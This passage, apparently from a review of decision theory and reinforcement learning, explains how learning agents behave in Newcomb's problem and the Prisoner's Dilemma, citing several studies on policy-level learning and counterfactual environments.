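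An earlier experiment seems to contradict the result for Newcomb's problem. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that unmodified reinforcement learners reached the solution with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two findings may concern different environments. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. A learner in that environment finds the million nearly every time it takes one box and hardly ever when it takes both, so it learns to take one. If the predictor responds only to the learner's overall probabilities of each act, the learner comes to take both, because the closed box is equally likely to be full whichever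 act it tries.

Learners that assign values to whole policies can do better. If a program tried "always take one box" for a while and then "always take both", it would find that the first earned 10 per round and the second 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. Selection in Topper's simulation works similarly, because each agent decides in a fixed way and selection compares their earnings over many rounds. But a program has far more policies than acts to compare, and Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen how practical such learning is.

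Later researchers have made the environments more demanding. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an environment can keep a copy of the agent, train it separately and respond to what the copy does. One such environment checks how the agent would behave if every reward so far had been zero. An agent's earnings can therefore depend on its behaviour in a history that never happened, much as in the counterfactual mugging. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies learners that guard against the worst case across a set of hypotheses. It also discusses Newcomb's problem and argues that neither CDT nor EDT accurately captures the problem's causal structure.
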